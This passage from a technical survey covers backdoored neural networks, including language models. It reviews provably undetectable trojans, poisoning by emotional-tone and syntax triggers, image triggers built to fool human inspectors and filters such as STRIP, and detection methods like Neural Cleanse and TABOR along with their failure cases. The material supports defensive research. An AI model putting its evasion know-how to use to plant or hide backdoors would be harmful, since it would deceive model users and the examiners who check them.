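Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results cover only very simple networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends them to networks of any depth, trained by any method, provided that honest vendors obfuscate their models before releasing them. An obfuscator makes a program unreadable without changing what it does, and a vendor might use one to protect trade secrets or private training data. Under this condition, an attacker can plant a trojan that is both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues had left that combination as an open problem.

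The proof relies on one-way functions and a much stronger tool called indistinguishability obfuscation. This tool guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have candidate methods, but these are far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Their version for language models also assumes a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, since a sentence has no low-order digits for an attacker to adjust.

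This proof compares a trojaned model with an honest one, both obfuscated so that they are unreadable. A customer can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models, at least while few honest vendors supply them.

### A trojan that unlimited computing does not reveal

All the trojans so far would be visible to an examiner with unlimited computing power, who could simply try every possible key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed this limitation for a class of deep networks. The networks must meet three constraints:

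- The first layer is a matrix A of random bell-shaped numbers that compresses n inputs into a smaller number m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so that different values coming out of the first layer remain different at the end.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trojan makes the network give almost the same output for two very different inputs, whereas trojans usually make a small change to the input cause a large change in the output. The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input x leaves the first layer's output nearly unchanged, and the later layers cannot restore the difference. In a system that compares images, an attacker could use this to make two different images match.

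To plant the trojan, the attacker picks z at random, then draws each row of A from the bell-shaped distribution on the condition that its product with z is tiny. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between trojaned and honest models is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Pichler and colleagues applied the same measure to training data, but here it compares complete descriptions of the models, including all the weights. If a network compresses a million inputs to a thousand, √(m/n) is about 0.03. An examiner who sees trojaned and honest models equally often would then be right at most about 52% of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

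This is because honest matrices have such keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of +1 and −1, so even if a random list has only a very small chance of making all m outputs tiny, some lists will do so. An examiner with unlimited time could therefore find a key in an honest network as well as in a trojaned one. The attacker's procedure is twice as likely to produce a matrix with twice as many keys, but nearly all large random matrices of this shape have close to the same number, so the bias is small.

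An examiner can exploit the small difference between honest and trojaned matrices with a quick calculation. Making each row nearly perpendicular to z slightly reduces the sum of the squares of the entries in A. In the example with a million inputs, the expected sum falls from 1,000,000,000 to about 999,999,000, while chance alone makes the sum vary by around 45,000 between honest matrices. This simple test achieves an advantage of the order of √(m/n), so no other test can do much better.

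Bogdanov and colleagues still have to assume that lattice problems are hard, but they use the assumption for a different purpose, to prove that nobody else can efficiently find a collision anywhere near as close as the attacker's. They define a trojan's strength as the smallest distance between outputs that an outsider can efficiently achieve, divided by the distance achieved with the key. A strength of 1 or less means the key gives its owner no advantage. In their construction, the strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

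Bogdanov and colleagues criticise Goldwasser and colleagues for not proving a comparable guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their key needs much smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. Bogdanov and colleagues say the strength of the random-feature trojan is below 1, because an outsider can efficiently find better adversarial examples without the key. The implementation by Collins and colleagues supports this. A random false key flipped about 49% of the answers, so someone trying random keys would need only about two attempts to change a typical answer. The criticism doesn't affect the proof that the trojan is undetectable, but it means the trojan adds less danger.

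Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration also has gaps. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, which is too large to reassure an attacker, and they left the exact distance for future work. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers for comparison instead of naming the type of clothing, because a final layer with only ten outputs would normally break the second constraint.

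In a separate test on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted key gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest output that any of three algorithms found had length 0.03. But this key was much stronger than the theorem allows. Bogdanov and colleagues concede that at such strengths the trojaned and honest models are no longer statistically close, though they consider it plausible that no efficient test could tell them apart.

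Two further papers from 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, gives a proof that compares the trojaned model with a copy of the clean model with added noise. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, offers a conjecture instead of a proof.

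### Attackers who control only the data

Every construction in this section requires an attacker who can write the weights, change the architecture or control the random numbers. Tampering with the random number generator is enough for the random-feature trojan and the trojan by Bogdanov and colleagues. An attacker who only publishes poisoned web pages for a developer to collect can do none of these.

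Kaneko argues that training a model on labels cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, because such training can plant only rules that it can learn.

Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attacker's four trojaned language models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, the attacker's and defender's models all stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models had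 memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that helped them classify new ones.

The defender in that experiment received correctly labeled triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained the examples by running a trigger inversion method on the trojaned model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, this method worked almost as well as correct labels. With three to eight, it needed more examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The search also used the exact text of the payload, which a customer would not normally know.

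The proof covers attackers who only choose the labels of poisoned inputs, not those who design the inputs themselves around a secret. Within its limits, it suggests that the cryptographic results are a poor guide to trojans that enter through training data. Khilar (2026) takes this view in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* and presents the recovery of trigger words from the weights of small language models as a practical example of Kaneko's argument.

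### Verified training and removal without detection

If examining the finished model cannot show whether it contains a trojan, a customer can try to check how the supplier made it. Cryptographic methods let a supplier prove that it carried out a computation correctly, and the customer can check the proof with much less work than repeating the computation. Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature trojan shows that such a proof must cover the random numbers used in training as well as the training steps. The customer could supply these numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them properly, or several independent servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

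Producing such proofs takes much more work than the training itself. They also help only if the customer has specified what the supplier should run. A bank that hires a firm for its expertise and lets it choose the method has no specification to check against. Proving that the supplier trained the model correctly also would not remove a trojan that came from a poisoned dataset.

A customer could also try to make any trojan harmless without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. For the loan classifier, this could mean varying the requested amount by a few dollars, which would destroy a signature in its last digits. But the noise has to be larger than the attacker's alteration, and adding more noise makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can also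 prepare for it, for example by encoding the signature with enough redundancy to survive.

According to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, removing a trojan more efficiently than by retraining requires some knowledge of the data. For example, suppose the customer knows that the correct output f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs, but doesn't know the weights. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The customer can choose r at random from a wide range, run the suspect model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. Even if x contains the trigger, neither input is likely to, so the result should be correct as long as the model is right on nearly all random inputs. This method would not work for photographs or text, because the correct output is not a weighted sum of pixels or words.

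## Experiments with triggers that people and input filters overlook

That kind of calculation can't be done for photographs and sentences. Someone who uses a suspect model on them can still try to catch triggered inputs as they arrive, by looking at them or running an automatic filter. Researchers have designed triggers to get past both.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, describe an image trigger by a mask, a pattern and a mixing weight. The mask determines which pixels change. A pixel with value x inside the mask becomes

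(1 − α)x + αp,

where p is the pattern's value at that point and α is the mixing weight. With α = 1 the pattern covers the picture like a sticker, and with a small α it is a faint tint. The mask can be tiny. Pang and colleagues found that a single pixel often gave an attack success rate above 95%.

### Patches, faint blends and per-image patterns

Li, Li and colleagues (2020) compared three triggers on the same task in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. They trained a standard image network to sort photographs into 200 classes and poisoned 10% of the training images. The first trigger was a white square with a cross, covering 0.8% of the picture. The second was the same square at a tenth of its strength. The third was noise across the whole picture that encoded a short piece of text. A separate network generated this noise to suit each photograph, so each had a different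 pattern.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (honest model: 85.8%) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 99.7% | 85.9% | 25.6 dB |
| Faint square | 95.8% | 85.1% | 45.8 dB |
| Per-image noise | 99.5% | 85.5% | 27.2 dB |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how close an altered picture is to the original. It is 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel, so each extra 10 dB means the squared change is ten times smaller. The faint square is by far the best hidden by this measure, but Li and colleagues report that it was still quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds, while the pictures with per-image noise looked natural. PSNR averages the squared change over the whole picture and does not measure whether the change forms a shape with sharp edges.

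Per-image noise is also hard to detect by looking for a pattern that recurs across inputs, though how hard depends on the data. Noise made for one photograph triggered the trojan on a different photograph only 23.3% of the time, but in a face-recognition model the figure was 98.1%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because faces resemble one another. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applies the same kind of trigger to models inside phone apps.

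According to *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), a shorter text hidden in an image as a trigger is harder for people to see but also harder for the network to learn.

### Warps and smooth changes

A warp slightly shifts a picture's existing pixels, as if the picture were printed on rubber, without adding anything. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) used one fixed warp as the trigger for every image. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the attack success rate was 99.6% and clean accuracy was 94.2%. On German road signs, the figures were 98.8% and 99.0%. Other warps of similar strength did not set off the trojan, so a tester who tried random distortions would probably have found nothing.

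Nguyen and Tran then mixed 25 warped road signs with the 25 originals and asked 40 people which were genuine, after explaining how the attack worked. The participants accepted 38.6% of the warped signs and rejected 17.4% of the genuine ones. They accepted only 8.7% of the signs when the trigger was a patch. The warp was much harder to see than a patch, but people who knew about the attack still caught about three in five warped signs. The warped signs they caught had a circle that was not quite round or an edge that curved.

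Low-frequency triggers change brightness or colour gradually across the picture, without the fine grain that makes noise noticeable, but they may be easier to see than that suggests. In the same experiment, a trigger made of wavy stripes fooled participants on only 2.7% of altered signs. In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) showed students pairs of images and asked whether they were identical. The students called 81.9% of images with a smooth trigger different from the original, against 26.1% of warped images and 4.3% of untouched copies. They also called 52.7% of images different when the only change was ordinary JPEG compression, so people who notice a change have not necessarily recognised an attack.

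### What inspectors see without the original

A user who receives a triggered image usually doesn't have the original to compare it with. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters. They collected 30,369 judgements from computer science students on images from 20 published attacks, half of them trojans and half adversarial examples. One group compared each image with its original, another first saw three ordinary images from the same collection, and a third had no reference. The table gives the share of images that participants called different or suspicious.

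| Image | Original alongside | Three ordinary images | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Instagram colour filter | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
| Warp | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Untouched | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

The colour filter is obvious next to the original image, but most people who saw the filtered image without the original took it for a normal photograph. With no reference, participants flagged 32.6% of warped images but also 23.7% of untouched ones, so their suspicion was only weak evidence of a trigger. PSNR predicted what people noticed side by side well (a rank correlation of −0.82), but much less well when they had no reference (−0.48). PSNR alone is therefore little indication of whether a user would notice the trigger.

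Image quality also affected the results. On large, detailed photographs, false alarms stayed below 5.5% in all three groups, but small patches were easier to miss.

An ordinary object can be a trigger without being hidden. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that mistakes anyone wearing a certain pair of black-rimmed glasses for a privileged user. A guard would see the glasses and have no reason to object. The stickers that Gu and colleagues put on stop signs work similarly. We can learn little about such triggers from the human tests, because a patch pasted into a picture looks out of place, unlike glasses on a face.

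### STRIP: blending each input with others

Gao and colleagues built an input filter that exploits the trigger's reliability. An attacker usually wants a trigger that works on any picture. Such a trigger should also work after the user blends the picture with another one, whereas the same treatment ought to confuse the model about a clean picture. For each incoming picture, the filter does the following:

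1. It blends the picture with N clean pictures chosen at random, which gives N overlays.
2. It runs the model on each overlay and records the probabilities y₁, …, y_M that the model gives to the M classes.
3. It calculates the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, and averages the N results.
4. It flags the picture if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log₂ M when all M classes are equally likely. The user runs the filter on clean pictures and chooses an entropy threshold that only, say, 1% of them fall below. The user needs some clean samples and black-box access to the model's output probabilities, but doesn't need a reference model or an example of the trigger.

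Suppose a model sorts road signs into four classes and the filter uses three overlays. For a clean picture, the predictions might be (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Their entropies are 1, 1.5 and 2 bits, which average 1.5. If a trigger controls the prediction under every overlay, each prediction might be (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with an entropy of about 0.24 bits. If clean pictures average 1.5 bits with a standard deviation of 0.4, and their scores follow a bell curve, 1% of them score below 1.5 − 2.33 × 0.4, or about 0.57. With that threshold, the filter passes the clean picture and flags the triggered one.

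The formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each overlay, not how much the predictions differ between overlays. A model that gave a different high-confidence answer every time would also score low. The method therefore relies on blended pictures producing uncertain predictions.

In tests with 100 overlays per picture and a false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught every triggered image in a collection of small photographs and another of road signs. On handwritten digits with a nine-pixel square as the trigger, it missed 1.85%, although Gao and colleagues write that misses always stayed below 1% at this setting. Making the trigger faint didn't help the attacker much. With a patch that was 90% transparent, the attack succeeded 99.93% of the time, but the filter missed only 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It also caught a cartoon cat blended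 over the entire picture. Ten overlays were enough for the road signs, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6 milliseconds.

### Triggers that do not survive the overlay

STRIP works only if the trigger survives the blending and then determines the model's answer. Delicate triggers can fail the first condition. In the example, if blending destroys the trigger, the model responds to the overlays as it would to those made from a clean picture. The average entropy is again about 1.5 bits, so the picture passes.

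Nguyen and Tran found that warped images had entropies in the same range as clean ones. The trojan in *LoneNeuron* responds to a very faint watermark that differs from image to image. None of the overlays activated it, and the filter did no better than chance at any threshold. The trojan had a 100% attack success rate and no effect on clean accuracy. People called the watermarked images different from the originals 4.5% of the time, about as often as they did for untouched copies. But the trojan requires an extra neuron and seven more lines of code in the model's definition, and comparing the model with a published design would reveal these changes.

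Li and colleagues also found STRIP less effective against their per-image noise than against patches and blends, which they attribute to the trigger being different in every image. That can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and Tran's warp is the same for every image and also evades STRIP. The warp and the watermark are alike in that blending destroys both.

A trigger can also survive the overlay without determining the answer. Gu and colleagues' yellow square worked only on stop signs, so it may have no effect on a stop sign blended with some other sign. If the trigger determines the answer in only one of the three overlays in the example, the entropies might be 0.24, 1.5 and 2 bits, which average 1.25, well above the threshold. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that worked on 98.2% of photographs from seven classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concede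 that their filter is not effective against such triggers unless the user already has triggered examples.

They also tried an attack designed to evade STRIP, the kind of test Pichler and colleagues call for. The attacker trained the model to give uncertain predictions when triggered images were overlaid with other images. The trojan still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies for triggered images resembled those for clean images. But the training also raised the entropy for clean images to more than 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and a user could notice that before any attack.

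### Emotion, style and topic in text

A text trigger can be an emotional tone rather than a fixed word or phrase. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite requests in a tone such as anger while keeping their meaning. They poisoned 1% of the data used to fine-tune four models of about 7 billion parameters, and the attack success rate was at least 98.25% in every case. On the task of sorting news stories by topic, accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed within a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's for three of the models, but Mistral's fell from 95.3% to 90.2%.

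A trigger based on emotional tone gets past filters that look for odd words. One such filter, ONION, deletes any word whose removal makes the text much more predictable. On the news task with the model Llama 2, it cut the success rate of a trigger of two inserted words from 96.7% to 25.75%, but the emotional trigger still worked every time. Another filter, which searches training data for unusual clusters, flagged none of the emotional examples in a different dataset.

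The experiment did not include human inspectors. A reader would notice an angry message but would have no reason to suspect a trojan. However, real users write angry messages too, so a trojan that responds to anger would activate in normal use, and a tester who included some angry requests might find it. Adding emoji to neutral requests triggered the payload 31% of the time on average, while capital letters alone did so 3.4% of the time. When the researchers rewrote emotional requests in a neutral tone, the success rate fell to zero.

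Sentence structure can also serve as a trigger. In the same experiments, starting a sentence with a subordinate clause triggered the attack 99.3% of the time on the news task with Llama 2. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger was 95.3%, compared with 95.75% for the model without the trojan. A topic, such as the company name in Hu and colleagues' file paths, is an even broader trigger. Reese and colleagues write that newer triggers, such as abstract concepts and the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

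### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Most recipients of a model can't inspect its training data. Those who can inspect it can spot the simplest attacks, because the poisoned examples are visibly mislabeled, like a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so checking the labels finds no mistakes. For example, if yellow squares appear on many correctly labeled speed-limit signs, the model can learn to associate the square with that label and later apply it to a stop sign with a yellow square.

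An inspector might still notice all the yellow squares. A variant called Hidden Trigger avoids this by putting noise in the poisoned training images instead of the visible trigger, which appears only when the attacker uses the model. However, participants in the *LoneNeuron* study called 85.5% of these training images different from the originals. In *Hide and Seek*, people noticed 70% to 80% of images with trojan noise of this general type.

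Finding the poison in a large dataset is harder than those percentages suggest. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images carry such noise, and that an inspector flags 70% of them along with 12.5% of the clean images, the false alarm rate of participants who saw three reference images. The inspector would flag 350 poisoned images and about 6,200 clean ones. At those participants' typical speed of about 3.3 seconds per image, checking the whole dataset would take 46 hours. Discarding every flagged image would still help if the inspector could do without the clean ones, but 150 poisoned images would remain, and Souly and colleagues' results with language models show that a small number can be enough.

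### Cameras, compression and traces inside the model

Many of these triggers exist only in digital files. An attacker who uploads a photograph to a service controls every pixel, but one who wants to fool a car has to put something in front of its camera. Gao and colleagues argue that physical triggers are generally visible because they have to work at different distances, angles and light levels, and a camera may not register a very faint pattern. The photographed Post-it note in Gu and colleagues' experiment is this kind of robust trigger.

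The warp is a partial exception. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the trojan still worked on 96% of them. But they had warped each whole picture beforehand. On a road, an attacker would have to distort the sign and its surroundings as the camera sees them. Nguyen and Tran also had to avoid simple stretching and tilting, because a change of camera position produces the same effects and could make clean photographs look triggered.

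Compression can damage faint triggers too, so a service that recompresses every upload might disable some of them without detecting anything. But an attacker can prepare for this. The watermarks in *LoneNeuron* survived JPEG compression after the researchers adapted the embedding method.

A trigger that is faint in an image can still have a strong effect inside the model. The network has to give the same answer to all triggered inputs, however different they look, so some of the activity in its later layers has to be similar for all of them. For example, emotional requests formed a separate cluster in Llama 2's internal activity, even though the filter that searched for clusters in the training data missed them. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found such a shared pattern for warps as well as patches. A search based on this pattern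 classified 93% of models correctly on average, but it requires the model's weights and a few clean images of each class.

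## Experiments in recovering an image trigger of unknown size and shape

The search that classified 93% of models correctly builds on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Most later trigger inversion for images does too. Neural Cleanse requires the model's weights and labeled clean images, but not the training data, a reference model or any triggered input.

### How Neural Cleanse works

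If the trigger is a 16-pixel sticker that makes a network classify any road sign as "speed limit", then changing 16 pixels is enough to move any image into that class. Moving every image into a class with no trigger takes a much larger change. Neural Cleanse therefore estimates, for each label, the smallest change that sends all images to that label, and looks for a label whose change is abnormally small.

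The change consists of a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a pattern Δ, which gives each pixel a colour. Stamping them on an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

This is Pang and colleagues' formula with the mixing weight built into the mask. For each possible target label y, an optimiser adjusts m and Δ on the clean images to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|.

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model confidently predicts y. The mask's size, |m|, is the sum of its values, so if the mask contains only zeros and ones, its size is the number of pixels it covers. The weight λ determines how much size matters. The procedure keeps adjusting λ to make the mask as small as possible while the model still labels more than 99% of the images y.

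A model with ten labels yields ten masks, and the examiner has to decide whether the smallest is abnormal. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). They find the median of the mask sizes, calculate each size's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is then

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

For data that follow a bell curve, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index is measured in standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median mask.

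Suppose a model has ten labels, and the masks for the nine clean labels have sizes 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105 and 108. The tenth label is the target of a small sticker, and its mask has size 20. The median size is 99. The trojaned label is 79 away from it, the others are between 1 and 9 away, and the median distance is 3.5. The trojaned label's index is 79 / (1.4826 × 3.5), or about 15, so the method catches it easily. The mean and standard deviation would work less well because the trojaned label distorts both, and it would be only about three standard deviations from the mean.

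Now suppose that the attacker used a large trigger, and the tenth mask has size 92. The median is still 99 and the median distance is still 3.5, but the index is only 7 / 5.19, or about 1.3, so the method misses the trojan. The clean label with a mask of 90 has an index of 1.7, so it looks more suspicious than the trojaned label.

A trigger can have a large mask without looking large. A tint that covers a whole 32-by-32 picture at a tenth of full strength has a mask of size 102, a size that would not stand out in this example.

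### What the search recovers

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In four of the models, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the picture, and in each case the search recovered a pattern in the same place as the square. For road signs, the recovered mask had size 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger.

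The other two models recognised faces, and their attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The patterns recovered from these models looked different from the real triggers, appeared elsewhere in the picture and were less than a sixth of the size. They still made the models assign the target label to nearly every image. A recovered pattern can therefore prove that a shortcut exists without showing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

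This matters when repairing the model. In one of these face models, Wang and colleagues disabled the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered pattern. The pattern then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A customer who tested the repair with the recovered pattern would have thought it had succeeded. Retraining each model to give correct answers despite the recovered pattern was more reliable, and reduced the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 6.7% or less in all six.

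In the trojaned model that recognised 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged the trojan's target label and 23 clean ones. That total is close to the 29 expected if trigger sizes follow a bell curve, since about 2.3% of the curve lies more than two standard deviations below the middle. The matching clean model had no flagged labels, however, so the sizes don't always follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues regard the extra labels as a useful warning because they are easier to attack than the rest.

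### Where its assumptions fail

The white squares suited Neural Cleanse. Each was a small, fixed pattern stamped on the pixels, worked on images of every class, and had a single target label. Every model also had at least ten labels to compare. Experiments have since relaxed each of these conditions.

Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square trigger on road signs and found that detection failed once the square was bigger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for a face recognition model with 1,283 labels. The limit depends on the size of the clean masks, which tend to be larger in models with more labels.

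*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found Neural Cleanse much less reliable on the same road-sign dataset. It often missed trojans whose triggers were squares or a browser logo, between 6 and 14 pixels across and placed in different corners. It also raised a false alarm on a clean model. These sizes are within the range Wang and colleagues had reported as detectable, so the method's success seems to depend on details of the trigger or the search settings as well as on size.

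Trojans are harder to detect when an attacker plants separate triggers for many labels. Neural Cleanse could still detect them with 3 of 10 labels trojaned for digits and 375 of 1,283 for faces, but detection became very difficult with more than 8 of 43 for road signs. The search still recovered the right triggers, but the comparison between labels failed because small masks were no longer unusual. If five labels in the worked example had masks of size 20 and the other five had sizes 98, 100, 100, 102 and 105, each trojaned label would have an index of only about 0.7.

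Several triggers can also share one target label. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, each making the model predict the same road sign. A single run of trigger recovery found only one of them. Three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

Searching label by label assumes that the trigger affects every class. The yellow square in Gu and colleagues' experiment worked only on stop signs, so no small pattern would send all images to "speed limit". Wang and colleagues' solution is to search separately for each pair of source and target labels. This worked in a test with one trojaned pair of digits, but it multiplies the search time by about the number of labels. Searching the face model label by label took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that abandons unpromising labels early. Searching all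 pairs at the same speed would take about nine months.

Comparing mask sizes works only with enough labels. With two labels, both sizes are equally far from their median, so both labels always have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and the comparison can't single out either one. With three labels, as in Gu and colleagues' road-sign network, the index is erratic. Masks of 60, 90 and 98 would give the smallest an index of 2.5 and cause an alarm, although those sizes give no reason to suspect an attack.

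*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared the limits of several detectors. DeepInspect trains a generative model to produce possible triggers. SentiNet looks for suspicious regions in each input, while Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data. MNTD, the paper's own detector, is a classifier that predicts whether a model has a trojan from its outputs on a few chosen inputs.

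| Method | What it examines | Needs clean samples | Large triggers | A different target for each class | Two-class models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepInspect | Model | No | Yes | No | No |
| MNTD | Model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| STRIP | Inputs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SentiNet | Inputs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation Clustering | Training data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
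| Spectral Signatures | Training data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the last three columns means that the method's assumptions allow for the case, but the method may still perform poorly. For example, Spectral Signatures did no better than guessing on small photographs when each class had a different target.

Xu and colleagues measured how well Neural Cleanse ranked trojaned models above clean ones. With ordinary patches, its AUC was 0.92 on handwritten digits and 0.91 on spoken commands, but only 0.54 on small photographs. The photograph models had a clean accuracy of only about 61%, which may have made their clean masks less regular. When the trigger moved each class to the next one, so that a 3 became a 4, the AUC was 0.51 on digits and 0.52 on photographs. It was at most 0.53 for triggers designed around particular neurons. Wang and colleagues had caught triggers of this kind in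 both of their face models, which had 2,622 labels to compare, whereas Xu and colleagues' models had ten.

In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) varied many of these conditions together. Their models had 47 trigger patterns at random positions and several ways of assigning target labels. On the models that classified small photographs, Neural Cleanse was right 66.8% of the time and detected 41% of the trojaned ones. This mixture is closer to what an examiner would face than a set of white-square triggers, but the result doesn't show which variation reduced detection the most.

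The search assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern on the pixels. A colour filter or a warp changes each picture differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. In one test, K-arm, a faster version of the search that concentrates on the most promising labels, caught all 20 trojaned models with patch triggers but none of the 20 with colour-filter triggers.

### A trigger that gives the search nothing to follow

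Neural Cleanse also relies on patterns close to the trigger having some effect on the model, because its optimiser starts from another pattern and improves it gradually. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI study, GRASP, which found that this is often true. The output of a trojaned model tends to change slowly around triggered inputs, and these changes can guide a search towards the trigger.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack, TrojanNet, that breaks this condition. It adds a separate network of 32 neurons to an unmodified classifier. The small network stays inactive unless it receives one of its triggers, which are four-pixel-wide patterns of black and white dots. Every label had its own trigger, including all 1,283 labels of a face recogniser and all 1,000 of a general image classifier. Every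 attack succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on road-sign models. It flagged the models with ordinary patch triggers, but gave TrojanNet an anomaly index close to that of a clean model. TrojanNet's triggers covered only 16 pixels, well within the size that Neural Cleanse can handle. But the network that TrojanNet adds is inactive on clean images, so it gives the optimiser almost no gradient, and the search ended with a pattern as large as those for clean labels. Even a perfect search might have failed, because Neural Cleanse looks for a label that stands out from the rest, and all 43 labels had triggers.

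As with other architectural trojans, comparing the model with a published design would reveal the added network. Tang and colleagues also suggest searching for the smallest pattern that activates each neuron. In an early trial on a neuron from the added network, the pattern showed where the trigger belonged.

### TABOR: ruling out unlikely shapes

Guo and colleagues tried to improve the search by studying its mistakes. They found that the false triggers were often very large, scattered over the picture or placed on top of the main object. TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults. To penalise scatter, for example, it adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

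s(m) = Σ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ (mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)².

A solid four-by-four square away from the picture's edge has a score of 16, because its border is 16 units long. Sixteen isolated pixels have a score of 64. A score based only on mask size would be the same for both.

To avoid patterns that cover the main object, TABOR requires the model to classify a picture correctly after the examiner blanks out the masked area. Another term favours patterns that produce the target label on their own, which helps to remove irrelevant pixels. TABOR then looks for outliers in a score that combines size, scatter and the model's behaviour in these tests, whereas Neural Cleanse uses size alone.

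The penalties made the recovered triggers more accurate in many cases. When the trigger was a six-by-six square in the lower right corner of a road sign, 87% of the area that TABOR recovered belonged to the real trigger, compared with 19% for Neural Cleanse. But large logos on detailed photographs were still difficult to recover. TABOR recovered only 9% of the area of one 100-pixel-wide logo, although it detected that the model had a trojan.

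These gains depend on assumptions about which triggers attackers choose. Guo and colleagues considered only simple shapes and symbols in a corner of the image and excluded irregular ones such as watermarks, arguing that attackers usually prefer simple triggers. They also argue that a trigger in the middle would hide the main object. This is true of a sticker, but a trigger that warps the image can leave the object visible.

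### ABS and FeatureRE: searching inside the network

ABS (short for "artificial brain stimulation"), a method from 2019, starts with neurons instead of pixels. It artificially raises a neuron's activity and checks whether the model moves towards the same label whatever the input. If so, ABS searches for an input pattern that excites that neuron. The method assumes that one neuron, or a few, can set off the trojan.

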